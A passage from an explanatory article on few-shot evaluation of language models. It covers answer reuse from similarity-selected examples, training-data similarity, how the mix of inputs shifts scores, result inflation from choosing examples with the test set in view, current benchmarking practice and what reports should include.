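On Natural Questions, reuse could explain the whole gain from similar examples. The closest question in the pool had the right answer for 24% of test questions. If GPT-3 had copied all those answers and scored its usual 28.6% on the remaining questions, its total would have been

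24.0 + 0.76 × 28.6 = 45.7%

The actual score with similar examples was lower, at 40.0%. But copying the closest answer can account for at most 24 of those points, so the other 16 must have come from GPT-3's own knowledge or from the other 63 examples in the prompt.

Having the answer in the prompt doesn't always help. On TriviaQA, the example question closest to the test question had the same answer about a quarter of the time, yet GPT-3 did slightly worse with the closest examples than with random ones. It could probably have answered many of those test questions without seeing the answer.

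On ToTTo, a baseline that copied the closest sentence scored 20.1 on tables that shared many column headings with the pool and 8.0 on tables that shared none. GPT-3 with similar examples scored 47.8 and 32.9, respectively. Its score was about 15 points lower on the unfamiliar tables, but its lead over the baseline shrank only from 27.7 to 24.9 points.

### Similarity to the training text

A different question is whether models do better on tests that resemble their training text. Yauney, Reif and Mimno examined this in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*. They compared multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of hard problems, with two large collections of training text, using six similarity measures based on word pairs, embeddings and how well a model could predict the text.

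None of the measures correlated significantly with performance, whether the prompts contained no examples or two. The strongest few-shot correlation, −0.64, was between the score of the model Flan-T5 and how much the task's word pairs differed from those in the training text. This suggests that tasks more similar to the training text are easier. Its p-value of 0.007 would be significant in a single test, but Yauney and colleagues ran 30 tests and so required a value below 0.0017.

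This finding doesn't prove that similarity to training text is irrelevant. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks may all have been similar enough to the training text for the differences not to matter. When Yauney and colleagues kept the task the same and translated its text, similarity did predict performance. A model trained mostly on English did best in English, and its accuracy tended to fall as they translated more of each text.

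Familiar language doesn't make a task easy. In one study, a model could classify forum posts as being about bicycles or theoretical computer science. It did no better than chance at classifying posts in equally familiar language by whether they were written before or after noon.

A test input's similarity to training text is different from its similarity to the in-context examples. Training text shapes a model's weights, while an in-context example puts an answer in the prompt, where the model can copy it. A test input can resemble millions of training documents and none of the examples in its prompt, or the reverse. The lack of correlation that Yauney and colleagues found therefore doesn't contradict the gains from similar examples.

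If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the training text, a model may reproduce the memorized answers whatever examples are in the prompt. Its score would then stay high even when the examples were less similar to the test input, and this could be mistaken for general ability.

### Applying a score to different inputs

Even when a few-shot score is accurate, it applies to a particular mix of inputs. Suppose that a model gets 90% right when the pool contains a close example and 60% right when it doesn't. If w is the share of inputs with a close example, its overall accuracy is

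w × 90% + (1 − w) × 60%

A model that is 90% accurate on inputs with a close example and 60% accurate on the rest scores 81% on a benchmark where 70% of the inputs have a close example. The same model scores 66% in a deployment where only 20% do. The scores differ only because the mix of inputs does.

The mix can also hide differences between models. Suppose a second model gets 82% right with a close example and 78% without one. Its benchmark score is 80.8%, almost the same as the first model's, but in the deployment it scores 78.8%, nearly 13 points higher than the first model.

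This calculation assumes that the accuracy for each kind of input stays the same. It may not, because inputs in a deployment can also be longer, messier or on harder subjects. "Close" must also be defined with the same encoder and cut-off in both places. A user can change the mix by labelling more data.

### A few examples from a pool of thousands

A system that selects a prompt's few examples by similarity uses the whole pool of labelled examples. Liu and colleagues put three examples in each IMDB prompt and chose them from about 67,000 labelled sentences. For Natural Questions, they chose 64 from about 79,000, a selection that would have been impossible with only 64 labelled questions.

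A few-shot score obtained with retrieved examples measures how well the model works with a large labelled collection and a way of searching it. To test learning from a few examples, researchers would have to limit the total number of labelled items, including those used to train the encoder or refine the prompt. The best IMDB result does not meet this condition, because it used the same large labelled collection both to train the encoder and to supply the examples.

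GPT-3 with similarity-selected examples is most fairly compared with other systems that use the same labels. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 41.6% with the best encoder. The best version of T5, a smaller model trained on the dataset's questions and answers, scored 36.6%, and RAG, a system that looks up documents before answering, scored 44.5%. On WebQuestions, GPT-3 scored 50.6%, T5 44.7% and RAG 45.5%. Similarity selection was therefore a competitive way to use labelled data, but these comparisons provide little evidence of how well a model learns from a few examples.

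### Choosing examples with the test set in view

Selecting examples automatically for each test input can be fair if the selection uses only the input's text, because a deployed system can do the same with every new input. If researchers choose examples after looking at the whole test set, especially if they know its correct answers, the examples may suit that test better than they suit future inputs.

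Trying several sets of examples and reporting the best test score also inflates results. Suppose ten sets are equally good, with a true accuracy of 75%, and each is tested on 100 inputs. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 82% on average. The inflation is smaller when all the sets are tested on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard with any examples. Choosing the set on separate data and then testing it once avoids the problem.

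Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, chose their examples with the test set in mind. They asked Google's Gemini and Coteach, an education tool built on Anthropic's Claude, to judge how much thinking school mathematics tasks require. The four categories were memorization, procedures without connections to the underlying ideas, procedures with those connections, and "doing mathematics", for tasks with no set method. They first tested both tools in October 2025, repeated the test seven weeks later, and then added two examples of each category to the prompt.

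| Tool | First test, no examples | Seven weeks later, no examples | Seven weeks later, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Coteach | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Fox and colleagues took the examples from a separate pool but picked ones similar to the test tasks in content and level of demand. They cite the GPT-3 experiments as support, but they used one set of examples for every task and knew the correct categories when they chose it. They didn't test random or dissimilar examples, so their results don't show how much the similarity contributed or how much the choice of examples inflated the scores.

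The test is also far too small to support the conclusion that examples have "larger and more reliable effects" than model updates. With the examples, Gemini got two tasks right that it had previously gotten wrong, and one wrong that it had previously gotten right. Coteach got three more right (p = 0.25 in an exact paired test). A score of 9 out of 12 has a 95% interval of about 47% to 91%. Six of Gemini's 12 results changed between the first two tests, which used the same prompt and no examples, although its total stayed at seven.

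Twelve tasks is already a small sample, and they provide even less independent evidence than that number suggests because they fall into three families. Four tasks are about converting or representing fractions, four use the fraction 4/96, and four use the equation y = 8x + 15 or a story about T-shirt prices that leads to it. Each family has one task in each category. Similar wording is a poor guide to a task's category here. Two of the tasks use almost the same story about defective light bulbs but belong to different categories, because one requires pupils to set up a proportion and the other lets them choose the method.

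Part of the gain may also have come from the examples making the question clearer. The prompt asked whether each task had high or low cognitive demand, but the scoring used four categories. Both tools received a guide that described the four categories, while the examples showed them in use. A prompt that asked for one of the four categories, with no examples, might have produced some of the same improvement.

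Fox and colleagues chose Gemini partly because it had scored 98% on mathematics and psychology questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, but it classified only 58% of the school tasks correctly. Solving a problem and judging what a pupil needs to solve it are different skills, so a high score on one is weak evidence of ability in the other.

### How evaluators choose examples now

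Standard evaluation tools usually don't select examples by similarity. The *Task Configuration Reference* of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, lists two built-in methods, drawing examples at random and taking the first ones in the dataset. Users can also supply a fixed list, but selecting examples by similarity would require custom code. By default, the program uses no examples.

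Few-shot prompts remain common for base models, which have finished pretraining but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of large open models, gives base-model scores on 24 benchmarks, 20 of which used between one and 25 examples. The results table gives the number of examples but not how DeepSeek chose them. The prompts for the finished models' mathematics tests contained only the problem and instructions.

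On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger DeepSeek base model scored 55.2% with 25 examples. The finished model scored 45.0% without a separate reasoning stage and 57.9% when it reasoned at length. The scoring methods differ, so the comparison is rough. Unless DeepSeek chose the examples for their similarity to the test questions, they probably contained few of the answers, so the base model must already have known most of what it got right.

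Some reports give more detail about their few-shot examples. *ShopX* (2026), which describes an online shopping model, used the dataset's first eight examples for a school arithmetic test and five examples from a separate validation set for MMLU-Pro. *MobileMoE* (2026), which covers small models that run on a user's own device, tests both base and instruction-tuned models with what it calls standard few-shot settings, ranging from no examples on several common-sense tests to 25 on a set of science questions.

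Independent evaluators often leave examples out of their prompts. Epoch AI, a research group, tests chat models instead of base models and asks them to reason step by step without showing them solved problems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also specifies prompts without examples, which suit models that have learned to follow instructions. Other settings, such as the number of attempts, vary. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* reports single-attempt results by default and averages several trials on smaller benchmarks.

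Fixed or random examples avoid the reuse that comes from searching a large pool, but the number of examples can still change which model scores highest. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares base models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Without examples, one model scored 77.4% and another 73.4%. With five examples, the first fell to 71.9% and the second rose to 77.5%.

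The ranking changed even more in the news-sorting experiment by Dwivedi and Soni. Llama 3.3 70B ranked first of the five models when given no examples and last when given two. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from last to third.

### What a report should include

To show what a few-shot score means, researchers should test the same inputs under several conditions:

- **No examples.** The prompt should give full instructions, including the form of the answer, so that examples don't get credit for explaining the task.
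- **Random examples.** The report should cover several draws.
- **Similar examples.** The report should name the encoder, the text it compares and the size of the pool, including any labelled data that trained the encoder.
- **Dissimilar examples.** These should show the same task with the same mix of labels, and come from the less similar half of the pool instead of the extreme end.
- **A nearest-neighbour baseline.** It should use the same encoder, pool and number of examples as the language model.

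Some studies already do part of this. *FewMMBench* reports results with no examples, and with four and eight examples chosen either at random or for their similarity to the test input. Malu and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt, from random examples to a paraphrase of the test input, and gave a 95% interval for the score at each level of similarity.

Scores by level of similarity are especially useful to someone with different data, who can measure how many of their own inputs have a close example and recalculate the expected accuracy, as in the change from 81% to 66%. The report also needs to give the number of test inputs at each level. If only 30 inputs have no close example, an accuracy of 60% on them has a margin of error of about 18 points, and a forecast for a deployment made up mostly of such inputs will be at least as uncertain.
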